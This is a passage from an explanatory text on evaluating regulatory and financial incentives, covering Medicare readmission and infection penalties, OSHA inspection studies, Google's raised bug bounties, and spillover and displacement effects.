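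The timing fits this explanation. In an interview with the New York Times (2019), Ody pointed to a sharp drop in adjusted readmissions in January 2011. Hospitals are unlikely to have learned to look after discharged patients better in a single month. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* reports that accounting for the new forms reduces the measured decline for the penalised conditions by 48%.

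The change in forms does not explain everything. In a later update, MedPAC found that adjusted readmission rates kept falling after 2014, though it could not determine how much of this decline came from hospitals recording diagnoses more fully. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that hospitals increasingly assigned patients to the most severe billing categories between 2012 and 2016, especially for heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, which the programme covered. Hospitals may have been responding to the penalty, but more severe categories also bring higher payments, and many hospitals were adopting electronic records at the time.

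McWilliams and colleagues suggested another explanation, which *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* also describes. Hospitals were admitting fewer patients of every kind in these years. Because a readmission is also an admission, fewer discharged patients will return if doctors become less inclined to hospitalise people, whether or not there is a penalty.

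Almost all the hospitals that could serve as a comparison came under the programme at the same time, so researchers had to look for other groups, such as patients with different insurance. *Patient Readmission Rates For All Insurance Types* (Ferro, Secemsky and colleagues, 2019) studied readmissions among patients with Medicare, private insurance, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (2019), where the team worked, reports that readmissions for the penalised conditions also fell among Medicaid patients, although their readmissions did not count towards the penalty. Hospitals may have improved care for everyone, in which case subtracting the Medicaid decline would understate the programme's benefit. Alternatively, readmissions may have been falling regardless of the programme.

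Researchers also compared hospitals with more and less money at stake. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals where Medicare patients filled a larger share of the beds did not reduce readmissions more than others, and an earlier study of 144 hospitals in New York had found the same. In contrast, *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found larger improvements between 2016 and 2019 at hospitals with more money to gain. For heart attacks, excess readmissions fell by 5.0 percentage points in the third of hospitals with the strongest incentive and by 2.1 points in the third with the weakest.

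Regression to the mean could explain that second result. Excess readmissions fell at hospitals with an incentive but hardly changed overall for four of the five conditions, so they must have risen at hospitals without one. Hospitals whose rates were high or low by chance would produce the same pattern as they moved back towards the average. Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues (2019), in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, attributed much of the apparent improvement at the worst-performing hospitals to this effect. Comparing penalised with unpenalised hospitals does not solve the problem, because Medicare selects hospitals for penalties based on their high rates, so the parallel trends assumption almost inevitably fails.

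The programme probably reduced readmissions somewhat, but by much less than the first studies suggested, and the evidence does not support a precise figure.

### Did the penalty cost lives?

A hospital can avoid a readmission by caring for patients better or by turning them away when they return. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* raises the possibility that emergency departments became less likely to readmit recently discharged patients. Hospitals can also keep a patient "under observation" for a night or two, which does not count as an admission. Zuckerman and colleagues found that observation stays became more common, but readmissions did not fall more at hospitals where these stays increased most.

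If hospitals turned away people who needed a bed, some of them may have died. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2018) found that, after the programme was announced, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose more than expected from earlier trends for heart failure and pneumonia. They did not rise for heart attacks. The increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals had turned them away.

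Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*. They found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the programme, and that the trend did not change when Congress passed the law or when the penalties began.

Both teams used Medicare records, and they disagree largely about what would have happened without the programme. Wadhera and colleagues compared the change across successive blocks of time, while Khera and colleagues looked for a change in the slope of the monthly trend. Changes in the patients make both results harder to interpret. If hospitals stopped admitting milder cases, the remaining patients would be sicker and a larger share of them would die, even with equally good care. But if hospitals also recorded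 more diagnoses for the same patients, adjusted death rates would look too low. The studies do not rule out that the penalty caused a small increase in deaths, but they do not show that it did. Even a small increase would matter, because preventing a death is worth far more than preventing a readmission.

### Refusing to pay for infections

In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain infections that patients caught there. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this prevented infections at 398 hospitals or hospital systems. The policy covered two of the infections studied: bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters. The study compared these with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which Medicare continued to pay hospitals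 to treat.

| Infection | Covered by the policy | Rate after the policy relative to the rate expected from earlier trends | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream, from central catheters | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Urinary, from bladder catheters | Yes | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, from ventilators | No | 0.99 | 0.52 |

All three infections had been falling for years before the policy, so a before-and-after comparison would have made it look successful. After allowing for those trends, Lee and colleagues found no sign that the policy helped.

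The infection counts came from a national surveillance system, not from the bills that determined payment. This mattered because a hospital lost money only if its bill showed that the patient had caught the infection there. An evaluator who relied on billing codes might have found a large fall in infections because hospitals had stopped recording them on bills.

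## Comparisons at a cut-off and at the date of a change

When a regulator singles out the worst performers, as Medicare did with its readmission penalties, the rest make a poor comparison group. But if the regulator selects them by a fixed cut-off, evaluators can compare the units just above it with those just below, which is called a regression discontinuity design. Suppose OSHA targets workplaces with more than 14 injuries per 100 workers. A workplace with a rate of 14.1 goes on the list and one with 13.9 does not, though the only difference may be one injury. Regression to the mean affects both alike, because both had about the same amount of bad luck.

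### Estimating the jump

Few workplaces are exactly at the cut-off, so the evaluator has to include others nearby. She must then allow for the fact that workplaces with more injuries in one year tend to have more in later years too. Some invented figures show how:

| Earlier injury rate minus the cut-off | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later injuries per 100 workers | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

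The estimated effect of being listed is −0.4 injuries. This is the gap at the cut-off between a line through the three columns on the left, which reaches 8.0, and a line through the three on the right, which starts from 7.6. A simple comparison of averages makes the programme look harmful, because workplaces above the cut-off later average 8.2 injuries and those below it 7.4. But workplaces above the cut-off also had higher earlier rates, and later injuries rise by 0.4 for each extra point of the earlier rate. For the same reason, even the two middle columns show no benefit.

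With real data, the evaluator fits each line by local linear regression. Let X be the earlier injury rate, c the cut-off and Y the later rate. For the line above the cut-off, she chooses a and b to minimise

Σ K((X_i − c)/h) × (Y_i − a − b(X_i − c))²

over workplaces with X between c and c + h. The resulting a is the estimated outcome just above the cut-off. She does the same below, and subtracts one a from the other. The bandwidth h sets how far from the cut-off she looks. K is a weight, which usually falls steadily from its highest value at the cut-off to zero at the edge of the window.

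The design assumes that without the programme, average injuries would change smoothly as X passes c. That would be false if, for example, insurers also raised their premiums at exactly 14 injuries per 100 workers.

Often the cut-off changes only the chance of an inspection. The evaluator then divides the change in the outcome at the cut-off by the jump in the share of workplaces inspected, as in a trial with missed visits. If OSHA inspects 10% of workplaces just below the cut-off and 30% just above it, the effect of an inspection is −0.4 / 0.2 = −2. This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cut-off that OSHA inspected because they were above it. A workplace with 5 or 40 injuries per 100 workers might respond quite differently.

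### How wide a window

A wider window contains more workplaces, which reduces sampling error. But if the true relationship is curved, straight lines fitted across a wide window can give the wrong value at the cut-off. Researchers usually choose the window's width, or bandwidth, to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate, which is its squared bias plus its variance.

That bandwidth leaves some bias, which an ordinary confidence interval does not account for. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a robust interval that shifts its centre to correct for the estimated bias and changes its width because the correction is uncertain. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends this method. *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) describes another approach, which is to choose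 the bandwidth that makes the interval's coverage most accurate. The evaluator should also show results for several bandwidths, whichever method she uses, because an effect that appears at only one may come from the choice of bandwidth.

### Bunching

The comparison breaks down if workplaces can choose their side of the cut-off. An employer with a rate of 14.1 might delete a sprain from the log to avoid an inspection. The group just below the cut-off would then contain the employers most willing to falsify their records, and the two groups would no longer be alike. (An AI developer that controls how much computing power it uses could similarly keep a model just under a legal threshold.)

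Bunching of this kind shows up in the number of units on each side of the cut-off. If 100 workplaces have rates between 12 and 13, 150 between 13 and 14, and only 40 between 14 and 15, some employers have probably moved themselves below a cut-off of 14. A formal test developed by the economist Justin McCrary estimates the density of units on each side and checks for a jump at the cut-off. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) provides a newer version. Neither test would detect movement across the cut-off if equal numbers of units crossed in each direction, so evaluators also check whether characteristics such as the mix of industries change abruptly there.

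### The injury-rate threshold for American inspections

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) applies this design to the programme in which OSHA ran its inspection lottery. The cut-off for OSHA's primary list varied by year and industry and averaged about 13.7 injuries per 100 workers, counting only injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Their December 2017 draft uses 154,808 pairs of injury reports from 61,702 workplaces. The first report in each pair shows which side of the cut-off the workplace was on, and the second, from four years later, gives the outcome. The gap is this long because inspections took place well after the injuries used to plan them. For example, OSHA used injury rates from 2002 to plan inspections from April 2004 to August 2005, so 2006 was the first full year after those inspections.

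The chance of a planned inspection jumped by 22.7 percentage points at the cut-off. There was no jump in inspections that followed accidents or complaints, which is reassuring because the list should not affect those inspections.

An inspection reduced the injury rate by an estimated 1.6 per 100 workers in the following calendar year, about 20% of the rate of 8 near the cut-off. After adjustment for year, state, industry and union activity, the estimated reduction is 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.4. A before-and-after comparison could not have isolated this effect, because the rate among all workplaces above the cut-off fell from 19.1 to 9.5 in four years, although OSHA inspected only 30% of them.

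Li and Singleton found no bunching below the cut-off and no jump in industry or union activity at the cut-off. Employers reported their injuries before OSHA set the year's cut-off, so they could not easily aim for a rate just below it. However, the cut-off sometimes stayed the same for several years, so they could have guessed it.

The size of the effect is much less secure than the jump in inspections. It depends on the window, and on whether the calculation corrects for bias:

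| Width of the window on each side | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear regression with bias correction | −2.4 (1.2) | −1.9 (1.0) | −1.8 (0.8) | −1.5 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.7) |
| Ordinary regression with straight lines | −2.1 (0.9) | −1.2 (0.7) | −1.0 (0.7) | −0.7 (0.6) | −0.2 (0.5) |

Standard errors are in brackets. The estimates shrink as the window widens, as they would if the true relationship were curved near the cut-off. Fitting curves instead of straight lines gives an effect of about −2 even in the widest window, which supports this explanation. The estimates from the narrow windows are therefore probably less biased, but they also have the largest standard errors.

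The results by industry show the same sensitivity. The estimates are −1.1 for manufacturing, +0.6 for health services and −0.1 for all other industries, and none is significant. No weighted average of these estimates could produce −1.8. One likely reason is that the windows for manufacturing and health services were about twice as wide as in the main analysis.

Li and Singleton also ran two placebo tests, one in states that did not take part in the programme and one on injury reports from 1996, which OSHA never used to choose inspections. Neither showed a significant jump in injuries at the cut-off, but the estimates were −0.28 in the other states and −0.50 in the 1996 data, compared with about −0.40 in the main analysis before dividing by the change in inspections. The placebo estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop in injuries at the cut-off without the programme.

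The measurements are also uncertain. Li and Singleton matched injury reports to inspections by name and address, and estimate that this missed about 17% of inspections. That would make the jump in inspections look too small and the effect of each one too large, so the true reduction could be 1.3 rather than 1.6. Employers also report the injuries themselves, and inspections raised the share of workplaces reporting none of these injuries by about 11 percentage points. Those workplaces may have become safer or may have stopped recording injuries. Li and Singleton point out that inspectors who returned to such workplaces rarely cited them for bad records, but inspectors may not catch most missing injuries.

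The total rate, which also includes injuries that needed only medical treatment, fell by just 0.6, a change that was not statistically significant. Inspections may have made injuries milder, as Li and Singleton suggest, or employers may have classified similar injuries differently. Chance could also explain the gap, because the confidence intervals are wide. The estimates for later years show no effect, but they are too imprecise to show that the benefit disappeared.

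This study therefore gives some support to the view that inspections prevent injuries, but it does not show precisely how many. Its interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of 42%, which includes both the 4% that Arnold Ventures reports from the lottery and the published 9%. The lottery is the better guide to the size of the effect because it does not depend on the shape of a line fitted near a cut-off. Peto and colleagues found a small, insignificant effect at the same cut-off using only data collected in 2007, and so did Li and Singleton when they restricted their data to that year.

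OSHA also sent letters to workplaces above a lower threshold, warning them that their injury rates were high. Later injuries were 0.2 per 100 workers higher just above that threshold than just below it, with an interval from about 0 to 0.4. This estimate is far more precise than the one for inspections because nearly every workplace above the threshold was due a letter, and it suggests that the letters did little or nothing to prevent injuries.

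### When the cut-off is a date

Many incentives begin for everyone on the same day. The evaluator can then treat the date as the cut-off and compare outcomes just before and just after it. This is an interrupted time series, and its usual regression is

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε,

where T is the number of months since the start and D is 1 from the start onwards. β₀ is the earlier trend, β₁ the jump in level at the start and β₂ the change in slope. A speed camera might produce a jump, because drivers can slow down at once. A reward for finding hidden hazards might instead change the slope, as people take time to start looking. *Temporal Discontinuity Designs*, a textbook chapter, also gives a version with squared terms for trends that curve.

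A date is a weaker cut-off than an injury rate. With injury rates, an evaluator who wants more precision can collect data on more workplaces near the threshold. With a date, the evaluator can't add more months near the cut-off, because there is only one June 2024 and one July 2024. Hausman and Rapson (2018), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, note that many studies that use a date have no variation between units. To get enough observations, the evaluator must go back many months, and more unrelated changes occur over a longer period. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 24 months may contain less information than 24 unrelated workplaces.

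Anything else that affects the behaviour in the same month will look like an effect of the incentive. People can also time their behaviour around the date. Someone who hears in June that a reward will triple in July has good reason to wait, which lowers the count before the change and raises it afterwards. A delayed response makes the effect look too small, because a comparison close to the date would miss it.

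### Google's higher bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays to outsiders who find and report security flaws in its software. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive targets, called Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records from January 2023 to December 2024 to test whether bug hunters responded.

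The treated programmes were the main programme and the Google Cloud programme, which split off from it in October 2024. They received reports of 957 distinct bugs from 487 people (the paper's monthly averages add up to about 927). Two other programmes, for abuse of Google's products and for open-source software, kept their rewards the same. They received reports of 367 bugs from 199 people. The study leaves out bugs that people found at special events or with Google grants.

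In the treated programmes, the average rose from 35.4 bugs a month to 48.3, an increase of 12.94, or 37%. In the untreated programmes, it rose from 14.9 to 16.5, or 11%. The increase in the treated programmes is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but a simple difference in averages ignores any trend. If the monthly number of reports had grown steadily by one each month throughout the two years, the average for the last six months would have been 12 higher than for the first 18, even with no effect from the rewards.

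Wang and colleagues therefore also estimated the jump in level and the change in slope at July 2024. They added a Chow test, which asks whether two separate lines fit the data significantly better than one. If S is the sum of squared errors around a single line through all 24 months, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around separate lines before and after the change, the test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / 20].

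The 2 is the number of extra coefficients in fitting two lines instead of one, and the 20 is the number of months minus the four coefficients of the two lines. A large F means that a single line fits much worse than two.

The study repeated the tests for three kinds of high-value bug, defined by tier, severity and merit. Tier is how sensitive the target is, severity is how damaging the attack could be, and Google's reviewers give a high merit mark to exceptional reports.

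| | All bugs | Tier 0 | High or critical severity | High merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in monthly average | +12.94 (p = 0.007) | +3.00 (p < 0.001) | +5.45 (p = 0.02) | +3.17 (p < 0.001) |
| Jump in level | +10.08 (p = 0.27) | +2.34 (p = 0.03) | +6.33 (p = 0.42) | +3.95 (p = 0.07) |
| Change in slope | −11.04 (p = 0.25) | +1.04 (p = 0.38) | −1.98 (p = 0.67) | +1.07 (p = 0.55) |
| Chow test | p = 0.004 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.14 | p = 0.03 |

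For all bugs together, neither the jump nor the change in slope is significant. The slope estimate is also implausible because, taken literally, it would cancel the initial jump of 10 within a month. The Chow test finds a change in the overall pattern, but growth that gradually sped up could also make two lines fit better than one. Wang and colleagues conclude that they have no definitive evidence of a causal effect on the total.

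Without Google Cloud bugs, which had made up roughly 40% of the main programme's reports, the total did not rise. The launch of the separate Cloud programme in October may itself have attracted attention. But a large grant in December drew some of the best bug hunters away from the main programme, which could have hidden an increase there.

The evidence is stronger for Tier 0, where rewards rose most. The published percentages imply about 6 Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after it. A steady trend can't explain this, because growth fast enough to raise the monthly average by 3 would have produced at least 38 of these bugs before July. The increase remains when Cloud bugs are excluded, and the untreated programmes showed no significant change in any kind of bug. The p-value of 0.03 for the jump is less convincing because it comes from one of many tests,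 but Tier 0 is where one would most expect an effect.

A change in labelling could explain part of the increase. Google first added numbered tiers to its published reward table in July 2024, together with the higher rewards, and its reviewers decide which tier a bug belongs to. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by about half, although Google had raised rewards for those too (from $31,337 to $75,000 for the worst flaws). Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters turned to more valuable targets. But the shares would also change if reviewers applied the new categories differently from the old ones. Having reviewers re-grade a mixed sample of old and new reports, without knowing their dates, would help separate the two explanations.

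### How strongly bug hunters responded to money

Economists measure such responses by an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The number of bugs rose by 36.6% and the average payment per bug by 177%, so the elasticity is 36.6 / 177 = 0.21. At this ratio, doubling the average payment is associated with about 21% more bugs.

| | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
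|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Wang and colleagues think the larger figures suggest that higher rewards could bring in still more high-value bugs, and that bug hunters may already be finding most of the easy ones. This is plausible, but the response was hardly larger for severe bugs than for bugs in general. The Tier 0 figure is very uncertain because it is based on only about 6 bugs before the change.

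The elasticities are also based on what Google actually paid, which depends on the bugs people happened to find as well as on the price list. In the untreated programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the price list stayed the same. Google therefore can't use the elasticities to predict how many more bugs a given increase in the posted rewards would bring.

### Old hands and newcomers

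People who had taken part before July 2024 found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs afterwards, but their share of all bugs stayed about the same. This fits the idea that the new rewards led experienced bug hunters to look for more valuable bugs.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they come across by chance and don't care much about the exact reward, while a few professionals go where the pay is best. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from another Google programme. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained, but the data do not show where they came from. Nor do the data show whether they were more skilled than earlier newcomers or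 worked harder because the rewards were higher.

Wang and colleagues name other things that could have affected the counts. Rival companies or brokers who buy security flaws may have changed their prices, though the study found no major change at the main competing programmes. New code may have contained more bugs. Finding a serious flaw can also take months, so six months may be too short to see the full response.

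A longer follow-up would allow for that delay but bring in more outside changes. The total kept growing in 2025, while Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year. By then, bug hunters were using AI tools, other companies had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of the two untreated programmes, making that programme a poor comparison.

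## Spillovers to those outside the programme

Google's higher bug bounties may have drawn bug hunters away from other companies. An evaluator who used one of those companies as the comparison group would have counted its loss as part of Google's gain. All the designs above assume no such interference.

### How an incentive reaches outsiders

Spillovers can occur through learning, as when an inspector shows a factory manager how to guard a saw and the manager tells a friend who runs another factory. Deterrence can also cause them. An owner might read about a neighbour's fine and repair his own machines before an inspector comes.

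Competition can raise or lower safety at firms outside the programme. If a safety certificate wins contracts, uncertified rivals may improve to get one, or they may lose business and spend less on safety. Displacement occurs when the risky activity moves elsewhere, as when drunk drivers take a road without a checkpoint or a firm sends its most dangerous work to a subcontractor that the rule does not cover.

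To see how this affects an estimate, let τ_T be the programme's average effect on the treated group and τ_C its average effect on the comparison group, both relative to a world without the programme. If the groups would otherwise have had the same average outcome, Y₀, then

measured difference = (Y₀ + τ_T) − (Y₀ + τ_C) = τ_T − τ_C.

Suppose each group would have had 100 injuries without the programme, and the programme prevents 9 of them in the treated group.

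| | Treated group | Comparison group | Measured difference | Change in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 91 | 100 | −9 | −9 |
| Comparison group also improves | 91 | 97.8 | −6.8 | −11.2 |
| Some risk moves to the comparison group | 91 | 102.2 | −11.2 | −6.8 |
| All the risk moves to the comparison group | 91 | 109 | −18 | 0 |

When the comparison group also improves by 2.2%, a 9% reduction looks like one of 6.8 percentage points, so the evaluator underestimates how many injuries the programme prevented. Displacement makes an incentive look better than it is. In the bottom row, the programme appears to have prevented 18 injuries but prevented none overall. A lottery does not solve this problem, because the treatment of one group can still affect the other.

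### Why similar conduct does not prove influence

Neighbouring firms often have similar safety records, but this is weak evidence that they influence each other, as Manski (1993) showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. The 1991 version of the paper gives the example of a teenager deciding whether to leave school. She may be more likely to leave because her classmates are leaving, which Manski calls an endogenous effect, or because of her classmates' family backgrounds, which he calls an exogenous effect. Or they may all be more likely to leave because they attend the same bad school, which is a correlated effect and involves no influence among them.

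The problem remains even if the only possible influence is the group's average behaviour. Suppose a firm's expected injury rate is

y = β × (average rate in its town) + h,

where h is the contribution of the firm's own hazards and β measures how strongly firms follow each other. Averaging over all the firms in the town and solving for the average rate gives

average rate = average h / (1 − β).

The town's average rate is therefore just its average hazard multiplied by a constant. Suppose firms average 8 injuries per 100 workers in one town and 4 in another, and all the firms within a town face the same hazards. If β is 0, the hazards alone produce the 8 and the 4. If β is 0.5, the hazards contribute only 4 and 2, and mutual influence doubles them. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

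Manski calls this the reflection problem, because someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, from watching a person and their mirror image move together, which was causing the other to move. Researchers can sometimes estimate β if they already know which firms influence each other and if hazards vary suitably within and between those groups of firms.

A more dependable approach is to study changes that affect one firm by chance. If inspectors choose a plant by lottery and injuries then fall at another plant, shared hazards can't explain the fall. The second plant may have copied the first or reacted to the inspection itself, but either way the inspection caused the improvement.

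### Inspections and sister workplaces

In their 2017 study of spillovers, Johnson and colleagues used OSHA's inspection lottery in this way to test whether inspecting one workplace reduced injuries at its sister workplaces (others owned by the same firm) and at nearby workplaces, whoever owned them. They measured the rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, per 100 full-time workers.

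Comparing workplaces that had many inspected sister plants with workplaces that had few would not be enough. A firm with a poor safety culture has more injuries and more plants on OSHA's target lists, so it also gets more inspections. Some OSHA offices also inspect more of the plants on their lists than others do, perhaps because they are tougher in general.

The researchers therefore began with the number of sisters that the lottery had assigned to inspection in the previous four years. They then controlled for the number they would have expected. If a workplace has one sister on the list of an office that draws 25% of its list and another on the list of an office that draws 75%, the expected number is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The lottery may pick both sisters, one or neither, and the difference from 1 is pure luck. In simplified form, the regression is

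Y = β₁ × (sisters assigned) + β₂ × (sisters expected) + controls + error,

and β₁ is the effect of having one more sister assigned by chance.

Among 35,461 workplaces in 8,851 firms, one more assigned sister lowered the injury rate by 0.029 (p = 0.012). But OSHA did not inspect every assigned workplace, and one more assignment led to only 0.57 more inspections. Johnson and colleagues therefore used assignment as an instrument for inspection, which amounts to the same division as in any trial with missed visits:

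−0.029 / 0.57 ≈ −0.05.

The average rate was 2.3, so each inspection reduced serious injuries at a sister workplace by about 2.2%. This estimate is valid if assignment affected sister workplaces only through the inspection, which is plausible because OSHA never told workplaces that it had assigned them.

The estimates grow as the sisters get closer:

| Effect of one more inspection on | Change in injury rate | Standard error | Change in percent |
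|---|---|---|---|
| Same firm, anywhere in the country | −0.050 | 0.02 | −2.2% |
| Same firm, same OSHA region | −0.175 | 0.08 | −7.7% |
| Same firm, same OSHA area office | −0.289 | 0.19 | −12.5% |
| Any firm, same local labour market and broad sector | −0.072 | 0.07 | −3.7% |
| Any firm, same postal area and detailed industry | −0.125 | 0.22 | −5.9% |

The 12.5% figure is very imprecise (p = 0.13), with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% fewer injuries to 4% more. None of the estimates of spillovers between firms is statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues conclude that these spillovers are probably much smaller than those within firms, but their figures don't establish this. The interval for firms in the same labour market and sector runs from about 11% fewer injuries to 3% more, which includes the 7.7% reduction found for sisters in the same region.

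A 2.2% reduction is small next to the direct effect of about 9%, but a firm may have many plants. If the firm has five other plants similar in size and risk to the inspected one, a 2.2% reduction at each prevents more injuries in total than the inspection prevents at the inspected plant.

The spillover biases the lottery's estimate of the direct effect by less than 2.2 points. Many comparison workplaces had no inspected sister, and some chosen workplaces did have one, so much of the spillover cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group from the other.

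The study gives only hints about how the effect spreads between sites. The effect was not stronger among sister sites in the same industry, as it should have been if managers were passing on advice about particular machines. This fits better with company-wide safety rules or with deterrence. Firms also have a reason to act at all their sites at once, because OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat offence if another of the firm's sites broke the same rule in the previous three years. From 2003, a grave violation at one site also gave the firm's other sites higher priority for inspection. Some of the apparent spillover may therefore be the direct effect of extra inspections at the sister sites, which the regressions do not separate out.

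The design also cannot measure the effect of the general threat of inspection. Any workplace with a high injury rate could end up on OSHA's list, and owners whose workplaces were not chosen in the lottery had as much reason to worry about a visit as those whose workplaces were. If that worry prevents injuries, it does so in both groups and doesn't show up in the difference between them. The total effect of having an inspectorate could therefore be much larger than the effects of individual visits.

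### Publicity about penalties

A neighbouring firm can react to an inspection only if it hears about the inspection. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications. A month earlier, in a region that already had such a rule, OSHA had issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper reported them the same day.

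Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers behind the lottery studies, used the cut-off for a regression discontinuity design in *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020). He compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above the cut-off and around those just below it. OSHA had not announced the cut-off publicly, so employers had little opportunity to aim for a penalty below it.

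In the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres if the original penalty was above the cut-off. The average was 2.3. OSHA did not follow its rule strictly, and the share of penalties with a press release rose by only 24 percentage points at the cut-off. The effect of a press release is therefore −0.40 / 0.24, or about −1.7 violations, a reduction of 73%. The online appendix by Johnson also gives results for wider circles:

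| Distance from the publicised workplace | Up to 5 km | Up to 10 km | Up to 25 km | Up to 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in violations per inspection | −1.68 | −0.84 | −0.81 | −0.66 |
| Standard error | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Change in percent | −73% | −36% | −37% | −30% |

The 73% figure is the best-known result and one of the least certain. Its standard error implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and inspectors found only 2.3 on average to begin with. The estimates for wider circles use many more inspections and are more precise. They still show a large effect.

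The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. A rough calculation shows where the figure comes from. The sample contains about 340 later inspections for each publicised or nearly publicised workplace, counting similar workplaces within 50 kilometres. An inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by an estimated 48%, so a 30% reduction across 340 workplaces prevents about as many violations as inspecting 210 of them. In a 2017 draft, Johnson made more conservative assumptions and estimated "at least 40", so 210 is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

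These counts can mislead because OSHA records violations only where it inspects. Suppose nine workplaces near a publicised one have 2 violations each and a tenth has 12, an average of 3. The press release frightens the owner of the tenth into preventing an accident that would have brought an inspector. OSHA then inspects only the other nine, and the average falls to 2, although none of those nine has changed. Johnson therefore repeated the penalty analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, rather than those triggered by accidents or complaints. Penalties fell by about 43%, compared with 45% in all inspections. This is reassuring, but the estimate for planned inspections is less certain (p = 0.07).

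Employers may have learned from the press releases which rules OSHA was enforcing, or they may have become more afraid of exposure in general. To separate the two, Johnson compared violations of the rules that the original workplace had broken with violations of all other rules. Both fell by 0.22 per inspection, which suggests that employers did more than fix the problems in the news. But the publicised violations were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by 15%. Given this difference and the standard errors of 0.11, it remains quite possible that some of the effect came from learning.

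Within 10 kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection in counties with above-average unionisation and had no effect in the others. Johnson attributes this difference to employers' fear of what their workers might do with the information. However, heavily unionised counties differ from others in many ways, and no lottery or cut-off decided where unions were strong, so the difference may have other causes.

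The contrast with the lottery study makes sense if other firms respond to news rather than to inspections themselves. Johnson describes research on pollution by Shimshack and Ward that shows a similar pattern. Environmental inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across the whole state, but those without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants. The two OSHA studies also measured different outcomes, and employers can correct a violation that would never have injured anyone.

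### When the risk moves elsewhere

Police and researchers in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested whether drivers would evade a crackdown on drink-driving (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*). They randomly assigned police stations to different kinds of checkpoint or to none. The main phase, in 2011, covered 183 stations. Each station first named its three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then always used the best place, while others moved between all three on random days.

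The researchers counted accidents in a station's entire area, including on roads that never had a checkpoint. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

At the fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks went by, probably because many drivers had learned where the police stood and taken another road. An evaluator with data only from the checkpoints would have concluded that drink-driving was falling. Counting accidents across the whole area mostly solves this problem, although it would miss drivers who moved into a neighbouring station's area.

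Displacement is not inevitable. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Bogotá that found signs that extra patrols had displaced property crime to other streets, but little sign that they had displaced violent crime. Other studies found that crime also fell in the streets around a heavily policed area. The evaluator has to measure the direction of the spillover because it can't be worked out from common sense.

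Firms can also move risk between their own plants. California's cap-and-trade programme makes firms hold permits for their greenhouse-gas emissions. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, found that firms short of money, unlike those with enough, shifted emissions and output from California to their similar, underused plants in other states. They also found that affected firms overall did not reduce their total emissions, and that those short of money increased them.

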